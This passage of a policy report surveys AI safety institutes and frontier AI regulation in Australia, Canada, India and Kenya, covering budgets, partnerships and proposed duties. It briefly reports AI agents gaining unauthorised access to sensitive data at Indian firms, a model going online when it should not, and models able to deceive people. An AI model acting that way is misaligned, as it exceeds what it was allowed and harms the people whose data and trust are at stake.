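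The committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give the security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already apologised to the inquiry and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He also described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't.

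### What the government proposed on 10 November

Albanese and three of his ministers then announced that they would legislate. Under the plan, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out, any frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of its models;
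- allow independent evaluation of them;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant penalties". The institute would give the regulator technical expertise. Officials said the institute would also carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

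Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, found that all six duties match recommendations in the committee's October letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the government was accused of vetting the letter before it came out, and that one senator worried about interference. If the accusation is right, the match is weaker evidence that the committee influenced the government.

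The committee published its final report in November, with 46 recommendations. It wants more money for the institute and "employee-like access" to the labs' systems for evaluators, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. Under its proposals, regulators could not penalise a company using what it must tell the authorities about a possible unauthorised act, though they could still investigate the act independently. This should make companies more willing to report such acts early.

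Very little of this is law or close to it.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute that tests models and advises regulators | Operating since June |
| Six duties for frontier companies | Government policy; no draft bill |
| New regulator | Government policy; size of penalties undecided |
| Evaluations by the institute | Government policy; terms of access undecided |
| 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach | Government has accepted them all and begun work; several only ask it to consider or explore a change |
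| Offence of failing to prevent harm by a model | Suggested in that review; no draft bill |
| Evaluators inside the labs | Committee recommendation |
| More money for the institute | Committee recommendation |

The government promised more detail by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. It still has to define a frontier AI company, perhaps by the computing power behind its models, by their capabilities or by revenue. It also has to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report one, and how much of a secret model an evaluator may see.

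Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU's AI Office has had similar powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, so the claim holds only for parts of the plan. The institute's dual role is more unusual, as it would test models for a regulator while also cooperating voluntarily with developers. Putting the institute so close to enforcement might lose Australia some goodwill, a risk Pralle and colleagues saw in Germany, but when Australia relied on goodwill, the email it received came three months late.

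Staffing is the more immediate problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the evaluators would come from and how anyone would know they were competent. The society has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. A$7.4 million a year won't pay for a thorough examination of every frontier model sold in Australia, let alone staff inside each lab, and the government has not yet said it will increase the budget.

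### Relying on American systems

Bradshaw told the inquiry on 18 September that ASD already had access to the most advanced frontier models, but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wanted companies to host and train models in Australia as a matter of urgency. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) also reports that she suggested the government could then require early access to new models.

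Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, worried that someone abroad could switch a system off. He wanted the computers, software, data and decisions all to be in Australia, particularly in a conflict. Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, spoke of gaining "access and influence" over companies that trained models in the country.

Local data centres would protect against a broken cable and might give Australia more legal power over the companies. They would do less about Crozier's worry, because OpenAI or Anthropic would still be an American company even with a data centre in Sydney, and earlier in 2026 the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners. The committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off even close allies. It recommended building up the country's own AI capability,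 including support for adapting open-weight models. This is a more modest aim than matching Anthropic, but once Australia has a copy of an open-weight model, it can use it without anyone's permission.

Copyright law also complicates the plan to attract training. An official in the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that it was the developers' "key concern" about training in Australia. The government has said it will not weaken the law for them, though it has explored changes that would let companies train on Australian material if they pay for at least some of it. The security agencies' early access may therefore depend partly on which copyright terms musicians and publishers will accept.

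### Canada's institute and its researchers

Canada reached the same stage earlier and with less drama. Its government promised C$50 million over five years in the 2024 budget and opened the institute that November, in the federal industry department. Weatherall gives the sum as around A$50 million, which makes little difference because the two currencies are close in value. By her figure, the institute gets about A$10 million a year, over a third more than the Australian one.

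The institute's research has two parts. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out government-directed projects. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a programme in which academics pursue their own questions. CIFAR also coordinates much of the national AI strategy with three existing institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, led the international scientific report on AI safety that Charlton quoted in his July speech.

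Canada therefore had many of its experts before it had an institute, while Germany still hopes to recruit some. Grants to Canadian academics also buy more research than salaries would, because universities already pay for offices and often for part of the researchers' time. But academics with grants work over years, mostly on questions they choose themselves. Canada's government could ask its own staff at the National Research Council to test a new model within days, as UK AISI did with Mythos, but it could hardly ask the same of a professor in Edmonton who has classes to teach.

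Most of the Canadian institute's visible results are contributions to work with other countries, including translation and marking for the Network's joint exercises. Canada and Australia also led the Network's work on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. In July 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart, as Khan (2026) reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*.

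This is respectable work for an institute of its size, but it would matter more in Canada if a Canadian ministry or company had changed a decision because of it. Canadian ministers do take an interest in AI safety. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, convened like-minded ministers to discuss safety. Both steps could have been taken without the institute's testing.

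The main Canadian group campaigning on advanced AI is AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit founded by Wyatt Tessari L'Allié. It gave evidence to the House of Commons industry committee on the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The invitation was a sign of access, since committees hear only some of the people who want to speak. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It would have created a commissioner to help enforce the Act, and Canada's institute might then have had an enforcement body to serve, as Australia now plans for its own institute.

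### What the British agreements promise

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026, eight days before the Australian institute opened. The two institutes are to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange good practice on testing, and do joint research, including on new ways to measure and manage risks. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Charlton and Ayres say both countries also promise to support the Network. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement will also make staff exchanges possible.

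These promises help a new institute most. UK AISI spent years finding out which tests work, and Australia can now avoid some of its mistakes. Britain gains less for now, mainly another team to share research with and an ally in the Network. Neither government announced funding or promised the other access to unreleased models.

Canada's partnership with Britain began in May 2024 and was at first more concrete. The two countries agreed to arrange secondments and share computing resources, and UK AISI was to let the Canadian institute use its priority access to Britain's public AI computers for joint research, according to the UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*.

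Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work. The first is developing compatible standards, so that each country can recognise security practices approved in the other. The second is sharing information, including sensitive reports sent through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also share what they learn about making their societies more resilient. The third is technical cooperation, with regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

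The renewed partnership is broader but vaguer in places. After two years, the governments are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement leaves out shared computing. The Five Eyes channel is the most valuable addition, because an institute often can't publish the worst findings about a model. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, by contrast, does not authorise either side to share classified information, but both countries belong to the Five Eyes and can presumably use its channels anyway.

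Much of what Britain can tell Australia and Canada about unreleased American models comes from UK AISI's access to them. Australia could come to rely on that access even more. The parliamentary committee suggests that labs training models abroad could meet Australia's evaluation requirements through the network of safety institutes. A test in London might then count towards compliance with Australian law, and another request from the White House could delay the test.

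## India and the gap between announcing an institute and building one

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, ten months before Australia, whose institute opened in June 2026. India's institute did not yet formally exist when an official spoke about it in October, and nobody has publicly named a director. Some of the research meant for it is under way, though, and India's cybersecurity agency has begun experimenting with Claude Mythos without waiting for the institute.

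### Twenty-two months of preparation

The idea came to India through the international summits. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), then at the think tank Carnegie India, pointed out that India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a ministerial statement in Seoul, both of which endorsed such institutes. They thought an Indian institute would keep the country involved in the international discussions. They also expected companies to support one, because the ability to test AI systems nationally could help prevent burdensome regulation. India did not sign the separate Seoul Statement that led to the Network and is not one of its ten members.

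The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) then consulted companies, academics, civil-society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's four-page written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question, though it covers computer chips, student fellowships and India's share of projects on GitHub.

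IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to the Government of India's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). After that, descriptions of the institute claimed more progress than had been made. andpurpose.world's *IndiaAI Safety Institute* (2025), a notice of a ministry call with a June deadline, described it as already established. But in November 2025 the government's new AI governance guidelines recommended establishing it, according to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), said the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

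Two months later the government advertised for someone to run it. Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026) set a deadline of 2 June and listed "finalisation of its scope of work" among the duties. A second advert, Digital India Corporation's *General Manager* (2026), sought a manager by 21 September to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design.

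On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, which is responsible for the institute, said the Mission would take on more safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). The latest account, from November, is that "efforts are underway to operationalize" the institute (Mint, *AI governance*, 2026). So the adverts are a better guide than the magazine. India doesn't yet have even the outward form of an institute, so it would be a stretch to call this isomorphic mimicry.

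### The hub and the spokes

A division of MeitY's Digital India Corporation runs the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme to build up the country's AI industry. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) says the Mission will "incubate" the institute on a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is a central team, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that join the institute and take on projects.

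The director's job advert is the clearest account of what the hub would do. The hub would design and oversee evaluations and red-teaming of AI systems developed and used in India, commission research, write guidelines and standards, and represent India abroad. The director would also recruit the staff and draw up the partnerships with the spokes. The hub-and-spoke design is sensible for a big country with good engineering schools, and Canada's institute also gets much of its research from universities. But Canada has a government laboratory to do the work that ministers ask for, whereas India has the spokes but no hub.

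The institute's legal footing is weak even compared with similar institutes in other countries. It has no statute, its director would work on contract, and the Mission incubating it has approval for only five years from March 2024. The institute would need a permanent home before that approval expires.

The spokes began work first. By December 2024 the Mission had chosen eight projects under its Safe and Trusted AI programme:

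- The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data.
- IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to reduce bias in datasets.
- The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems.
- A defence institute in Pune and a company, Mindgraph, are working on AI for security that can explain its outputs and protect privacy.
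- IIT Delhi and partners are developing methods of machine learning that protect privacy.
- IIIT Delhi, a separate university, is building tools to assess fairness.
- Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets people take part in auditing algorithms.
- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is building Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the risks and transparency of large language models.

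Shrivastava's total of 13 implies five more since then, presumably from a second call for proposals that covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection.

Of the first eight projects, only the Jodhpur and Amrita ones deal directly with large general-purpose models, judging by their titles. None of the eight titles mentions cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government body, is a partner in three of the projects, which gives those three a possible user in government.

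There is little public evidence of results. The government has published the projects' titles and hosts but has not shown that a ministry or company uses any of the tools. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A bias toolkit can be useful without being a benchmark, but one would want a dozen research teams with a hub to coordinate them to produce a shared benchmark in Indian languages.

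### ₹20.46 crore

The Mission's budget is ₹10,371.92 crore (one crore is ten million) over five years, or about US$1.2 billion at the late-2024 exchange rate. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) breaks it down as follows.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian foundation models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
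| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety programme gets ₹20.46 crore (about US$2.4 million) over five years, a fifth of the sum for overheads. The five-year total is roughly half of what Australia's institute gets in one year, and it has to cover the 13 projects as well as the institute. The cabinet approved the Mission's budget ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so nobody worked out the figure with an institute in mind. Later budgets may add to it. Foreign donors could not easily make up the shortfall for any charities among the spokes, because Indian law restricts foreign donations.

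The government has also been slow to pay out what it approved. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) cites another parliamentary reply showing that the Mission received ₹21.79 crore in the 2024–25 financial year, against a revised estimate of ₹173 crore, and ₹379.15 crore in 2025–26, against a revised estimate of ₹800 crore. Together, that is about ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the five-year total. At the time of the reply, the government had released nothing for 2026–27.

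The reply does not break these sums down by programme. If the safety programme had received the same 3.9% of its allocation, it would have got about ₹80 lakh (₹8 million, or under US$100,000) in two years. It may have received more, since it chose its first projects early. But even the full allocation would not pay for a team like Australia's.

### Frontier models or caste and language

Indian writers on the subject mostly agree that the country needs a better way to test AI systems, but they disagree about what the tests should look for and whether an institute without legal powers can achieve much.

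Rudra Chaudhuri, of the Global Innovation Square in Delhi, argued for independent testing of powerful models in the Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026. He wrote that no Indian body exists solely to test models before they reach Indian users, whether they come from California or an Indian start-up. He said that officers in the armed forces keep asking how they would know whether an Indian model suits them, and that they shouldn't have to take the seller's word. He also thinks India will have little influence on international standards without its own test results. He wants an institute with the stature of India's space agency, which seems far more ambitious than a contract post in the Digital India Corporation.

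Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, would go further. He told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that he wants a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of an unsafe model. His firm would probably gain business from such rules. He also wants the tests to cover caste, religion, gender, language and regional accents, so he sees room to address both frontier risks and Indian social harms.

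Others would put social harms first. Sahiba, who worked on AI at The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank, argued in *India’s AI Safety Institute* (2024) for a framework that deals with applications in areas such as healthcare, finance and logistics. Sahiba saw safety as a social problem as well as a technical one, because the harm an AI system does depends on the society that uses it. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others’ models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep the rules for models voluntary for now but make them binding on anyone who uses AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services.

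Neither of them denies that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Sahiba thought India could learn from the British institute's flexible, start-up style. Their argument is about what India should do first, and it is a strong one for a small institute. UK AISI already tests whether chatbots help people make anthrax, but it is unlikely to check whether a loan system in Bihar gives people lower scores for having a surname associated with a low caste. In the Network's exercise on agents, two of the three languages in which automated judges did worst were Indian. Tests for such problems need native speakers and models that are already on sale, and India has plenty of both. The government's description of the institute, with its emphasis on Indian datasets and linguistic diversity, is closer to Sahiba's view than to Britain's.

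But the more dramatic risks have become harder to treat as a foreign concern. In April 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to Indian banks. India's cybersecurity agency later disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to sensitive data at Indian firms. The agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

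Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, doubted the safety institute model. Sridhar, who teaches law in Chennai, argued that voluntary standards amount to self-regulation, since each company decides whether to follow them, and that light regulation had already failed to protect Indians' personal data. She wanted institutes to support regulators with real powers, as the EU's AI Office does. Her argument about voluntary standards still holds. Her fear that the institute would be India's only guide on AI for some time is now less convincing, because the central bank and the telecoms regulator have since drafted AI rules for their own industries. These regulators could use an institute to check what a bank or phone company claims about its models.

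### The agency that got Mythos

Meanwhile, the cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has taken on the most urgent part of the work. In June and July 2026 it ran ten exercises on attacks that use frontier AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 public and private organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps*.

India also wanted access to Mythos itself. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that the government was negotiating with Washington for a place in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for selected organisations. By early November CERT-In had the model and was using it to look for software flaws. The agency kept the experiments small because it did not want to send sensitive government data to the outside servers that run the model.

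In one respect this put India ahead of Germany, whose cybersecurity agency had not run its own tests on Mythos by October, even though Germany's institute was built around that agency. But CERT-In is using Mythos as a tool to find holes in software such as a power company's, not testing how dangerous the model is or whether its safeguards work in Hindi. No Indian body is clearly responsible for that testing yet.

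CERT-In's progress also weakens the political case for building the institute quickly. If ministers worry mainly about attacks on banks, they already have an agency that trains the banks and has the model.

### Why the institute is late

The government hasn't explained the delay in public, so the best evidence is what it managed to do in the same period.

Slow budgeting does little to explain why the institute has no director. The Mission had planned for 10,000 or more graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and by June 2026 it offered over 45,000, even though the government had released little of the Mission's money. If the Mission could offer that many processors, a shortage of cash could hardly have prevented the ministry from hiring one director. The size of the safety budget will matter more once the institute has a director and tries to hire a team.

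The lack of staff looks more like a result of the delay than its cause. The first advert for the safety programme, from the Digital India Corporation (2026), is dated 1 January 2026 and was for an assistant manager. The advert for a director came about 16 months after the announcement. The ministry may have struggled to find a good candidate since then, particularly for a contract job with an undefined scope, but that can't explain the delay before it advertised. A change at the top of the Mission may have added to the delay. The new chief executive and chief operating officer took over on 5 June, three days after applications closed, as Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reported.

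The governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended three new bodies. By the following April, MeitY had set up two of them, a group of senior officials and an expert committee. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists their members, nearly all of whom already had senior jobs in government, universities or industry associations. The third body, the institute, was the only one that needed its own staff and a decision about what they would do.

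That decision seems to have been a large part of the problem. The government liked the idea of an institute but didn't settle what this one was for. In 2024 the ministry avoided the question of whether it would advise or regulate. In May 2026 it left the scope to a future director, and in September it was still looking for help with the institutional design. There is no sign that officials shared Sridhar's doubts about voluntary institutes. The government favored voluntary rules and had argued until recently that they and the existing laws were enough.

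The government acted more decisively, by contrast, on domestic models. The Mission allocated ₹988.6 crore to a single developer, BharatGen, according to The Free Press Journal's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, which notes that another report gives a larger sum. The lower figure is 48 times the whole safety budget. On the first anniversary of Vaishnaw's announcement, a public–private research organisation for "sovereign" AI opened with a founding director, a board and a headquarters in Gujarat, according to Business Today's *India launches IAIRO to move from AI strategy to sovereign execution* (2026). The ministry's June list of the Mission's achievements covered chips, models, applications, students and data labs, but not safety. On 26 November the government launched another family of Indian models, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1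 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

None of this proves that work on the models delayed the institute. Safety work costs so little by comparison that the two hardly compete for money, though they do compete for the attention of the same few officials. Low priority combined with an unsettled purpose fits the record better than a shortage of money or candidates.

The preference for Indian models is also a reason to have an institute. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* reports that officials are considering whether to tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models, and that one official claimed some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the leading models' capacity. A department that has to switch would want someone other than the developer to check that figure.

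A new law may force the decision. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that by mid-November the ministry had moved its target to December at the earliest, with a bill possible in the budget session. An official told NDTV that one option for the most powerful models is "a vetting process before it rolls out" (*India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*).

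The officials did not say who would do the vetting. Others in the ministry would prefer to leave much of the regulation to the authorities for each industry, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*. The institute is a natural candidate for testing the models, but if the law comes before the institute has hired its staff, ministers will probably give the work to CERT-In.

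## Kenya, the Network's African member

India has announced an AI safety institute but does not belong to the Network. Kenya has no institute, but it has been a member since 2024 and has helped with two of the three joint tests. Much of Africa's research on AI risk comes from small programmes and university centres that depend on foreign donors. Their researchers disagree about what "AI safety" should mean in Africa, and the donors have some influence on the answer.

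### A seat without an institute

Kenya joined the Network in September 2024, when the American secretaries of state and commerce announced the first members. Two months later Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, led the country's delegation to the first meeting in San Francisco. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* celebrated Kenya as a founding member and the only one from Africa.

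Before that meeting, CSIS had suggested that members such as Kenya begin with specialised tasks, and that developing countries might notice risks the other members had missed. Kenya's part in the joint tests, mostly Kiswahili work and some new tasks on fraud, closely resembled what CSIS had suggested.

Most of the other participants in those tests are institutes, but the Kenyan team does not appear to be one. A web search finds no Kenyan AI safety institute, and *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper led by Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance, found no dedicated institute anywhere in Africa. It did count Kenya among a handful of African states with meaningful activity on AI safety, along with Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Kenya did not have to do much to stand out, as only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete on safety, accuracy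 or reliability, according to a finding quoted in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

Several parts of the Kenyan state deal with AI in other ways. Thigo handles the diplomacy, which Kenya has done well. In December 2025 Kenya led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. A directorate in the ICT ministry promotes the use of AI. The Economic Times' *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026) names it as a leader of a scheme to spread voice-based AI in farming, health and public services. The Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator, has a "sandbox" for supervising new AI applications.

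None of these is known to test foreign models. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo calls Kenya's membership and the sandbox encouraging first steps but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

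Researchers with British and Canadian funding helped to draft the government's 2025 national AI strategy. The strategy has not led to an institute, and Kenya is still writing its AI policy. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that officials and academics met at Daystar University in September 2026 to discuss AI's growing capabilities and heard the main findings of the International AI Safety Report. So the more extreme risks have at least come up before the policy is finished.

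### Who in Kenya could use the tests

Kenya would have uses for safety testing even if it weren't in the Network. The University of Embu built BESHTE, a chatbot that gives young people information about HIV in English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang. About 500 people had used it by April 2025, according to *AI for Development* (2025), a review by Britain's foreign and aid ministry (FCDO), which supports the project. Bad advice about HIV could do harm, and the Network's tests in standard Swahili can't show whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Sheng.

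Kenya wouldn't need access to unreleased models for this kind of work. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* discusses shared models as a practical way for poorer countries to take part in safety research. Its definition of "open-access" covers both models that people can download and models they can only use through an online service.

Nairobi has people who could do some of the testing. Kiplangat Korir, who is building a research lab there called MsingiAI, has written about safety research's language gap in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. Kenya lacks a public body with the money to commission such people and a reason to act on their results. The Communications Authority may be the best candidate, because it could ask for test results before letting an application leave the sandbox.

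### ILINA and the most extreme risks

The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on catastrophic risks from AI and on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law at Strathmore in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a PhD student at Cambridge. LawAI's page on him lists his recent subjects as legal liability for highly capable AI, the Global South's role in governing catastrophic risks, and algorithmic discrimination.

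The programme combines teaching with junior research fellowships. The seminar for its fourth round covered the main laws, standards and voluntary commitments of the previous two or three years, and then the basics of social science research (ILINA Program's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*).

The ILINA Program is open about its aims. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited research on how existing legal rules could help prevent a catastrophe, how to stop people using advanced AI for large biological attacks, and how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The last topic is closer to campaigning than to research, because it assumes that those governments should be more concerned.

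The list for the fifth round, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, starts with a more local topic, guidance for African policymakers. The program welcomes projects that turn test results, or data on AI's effects in African countries, into recommendations. The advice must still serve "AI safety objectives", but a Kenyan official would probably find it more useful than a paper on existential risk.

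ILINA sought $12,000 stipends for its junior fellows on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects. One top salary at UK AISI would pay for about 16 such stipends. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* shows that the appeal is $79,950 short of its goal. ILINA tells donors that it has helped Africans join leading AI governance organisations. This is good for the fellows and probably for the organisations, but less clearly good for Kenya if the jobs are in London or Washington.

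ILINA's contact with African policymakers is harder to trace than its contact with American think tanks. Grace Chege, one of its junior scholars, spoke on an international panel in February 2025 (Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025)). Three months later, Brookings also published *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, in which Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) asked the Africa AI Council, a continental policy body, to convene a temporary working group on safety and security. The request is modest and sensible, but its publication in Washington does not show that anyone in Nairobi or at the African Union has used ILINA's work, though some contact may be private.

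### British and Canadian money for African labs

The largest public source of money for this kind of research is AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that Britain runs with Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). The British government announced it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its early targets included at least eight AI labs at African universities and help with regulation for at least ten countries, according to DevelopmentAid's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI*.

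The partnership was worth £38 million at its launch, according to AI4D. By April 2025 it was worth £63.6 million, of which Britain was paying £53 million, and it was due to run until March 2029. Most of the money funds work on crops, maternal health, African languages and AI policy, with "responsible AI" as the common theme, rather than safety research in the British institute's sense.

Of the projects the programme supports, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the closest to a safety institute. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025. Its leaders are Jonathan Shock, who runs the university's AI initiative, and Rachel Adams, the centre's chief executive and a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the programme's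 twelfth lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to concentrate on policy and governance.

Neither funder's announcement says how much the hub gets. The programme's other grants give an idea of the scale:

- C$1 million over four years for a lab at Makerere University in Uganda, according to IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab*.
- C$1.7 million over four years for research on AI and labour markets, in which the University of Cape Town takes part (IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network*).
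- Nearly C$2 million over four years for a lab that mentors African developers in responsible AI (IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*).

If the hub's grant is similar, even C$2 million in total would be a fifth of what Canada's institute gets in a year. That amount could pay for a small team and some students, but not for much testing of frontier models.

The plans are broad for a budget of that size. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists honours courses in AI safety and technical AI safety, red-teaming workshops, hackathons, and training in AI diplomacy for policymakers. There are places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub also plans simple tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and ways to red-team systems that Africans have trained (UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*).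 The teaching may matter most, since any future African institute will need staff.

### Who chooses the questions, and for how long

The funders choose the broad subject, and the researchers choose much of what they do within it. The University of Cape Town's *IDRC Call for Concept Notes* (2025), which sought research on AI's social and economic effects, shows the usual method. IDRC set the themes and offered C$1 million over 36 months, and organisations based in Africa proposed the projects. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* set out four tasks for the hub that leave it a lot of room: training people to detect harm, developing governance frameworks and tools for African conditions, involving communities, and giving Africans more influence on global rules.

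A major part of the hub's current work is on harm to women and girls. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes how the hub's researchers meet community organisations to build a register of cases and a way of classifying them. The subject also fits the donors' priorities. Britain officially lists gender equality as a significant objective of AI4D, and the programme pays consultants to help its grantees include gender and disability in their work. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers would have put the subject first with their own money, but they might well have, because deepfake abuse and online threats are serious problems.

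The programme judges its effect on AI policy by how many African and Asian countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance produces with money from the same programme. The centre uses more than 150 researchers and planned to publish all the evidence, which makes the scores harder to tilt. Even so, a funder should not rely on a grantee's index to judge whether its grants have worked.

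Grants in this programme often lead to more grants. Sweden and Canada paid for the first phase from 2020, and 15 of the 34 projects in the British review's first year came from that phase. The AI lab at Kwame Nkrumah University in Ghana has since won €1.03 million from the French embassy and separate money from the British aid office there. But a foreign donor can also shut down. The American aid agency USAID had agreed to help fund computing power for African researchers before the Trump administration broke it up. AI4D then began discussing extra money for computing with the Canadian foreign ministry.

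So the labs have some protection against losing one donor, but little against foreign donors in general losing interest. The Cape Town hub is more secure than an independent charity would be because it is based at a university. Shock would presumably keep his academic post after the grant ended, and the university could keep teaching the honours courses. The community research and the doctoral places would be harder to sustain.

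### What safety should mean in Africa

Orembo makes the clearest case against copying the British idea of AI safety. She separates "model risks", such as a system that can deceive people or help with a biological attack, from "deployment risks", which depend on where and how people use a system and can arise even if the model passes every test at UK AISI. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that allows no appeal. Language can also make a system dangerous, and she cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

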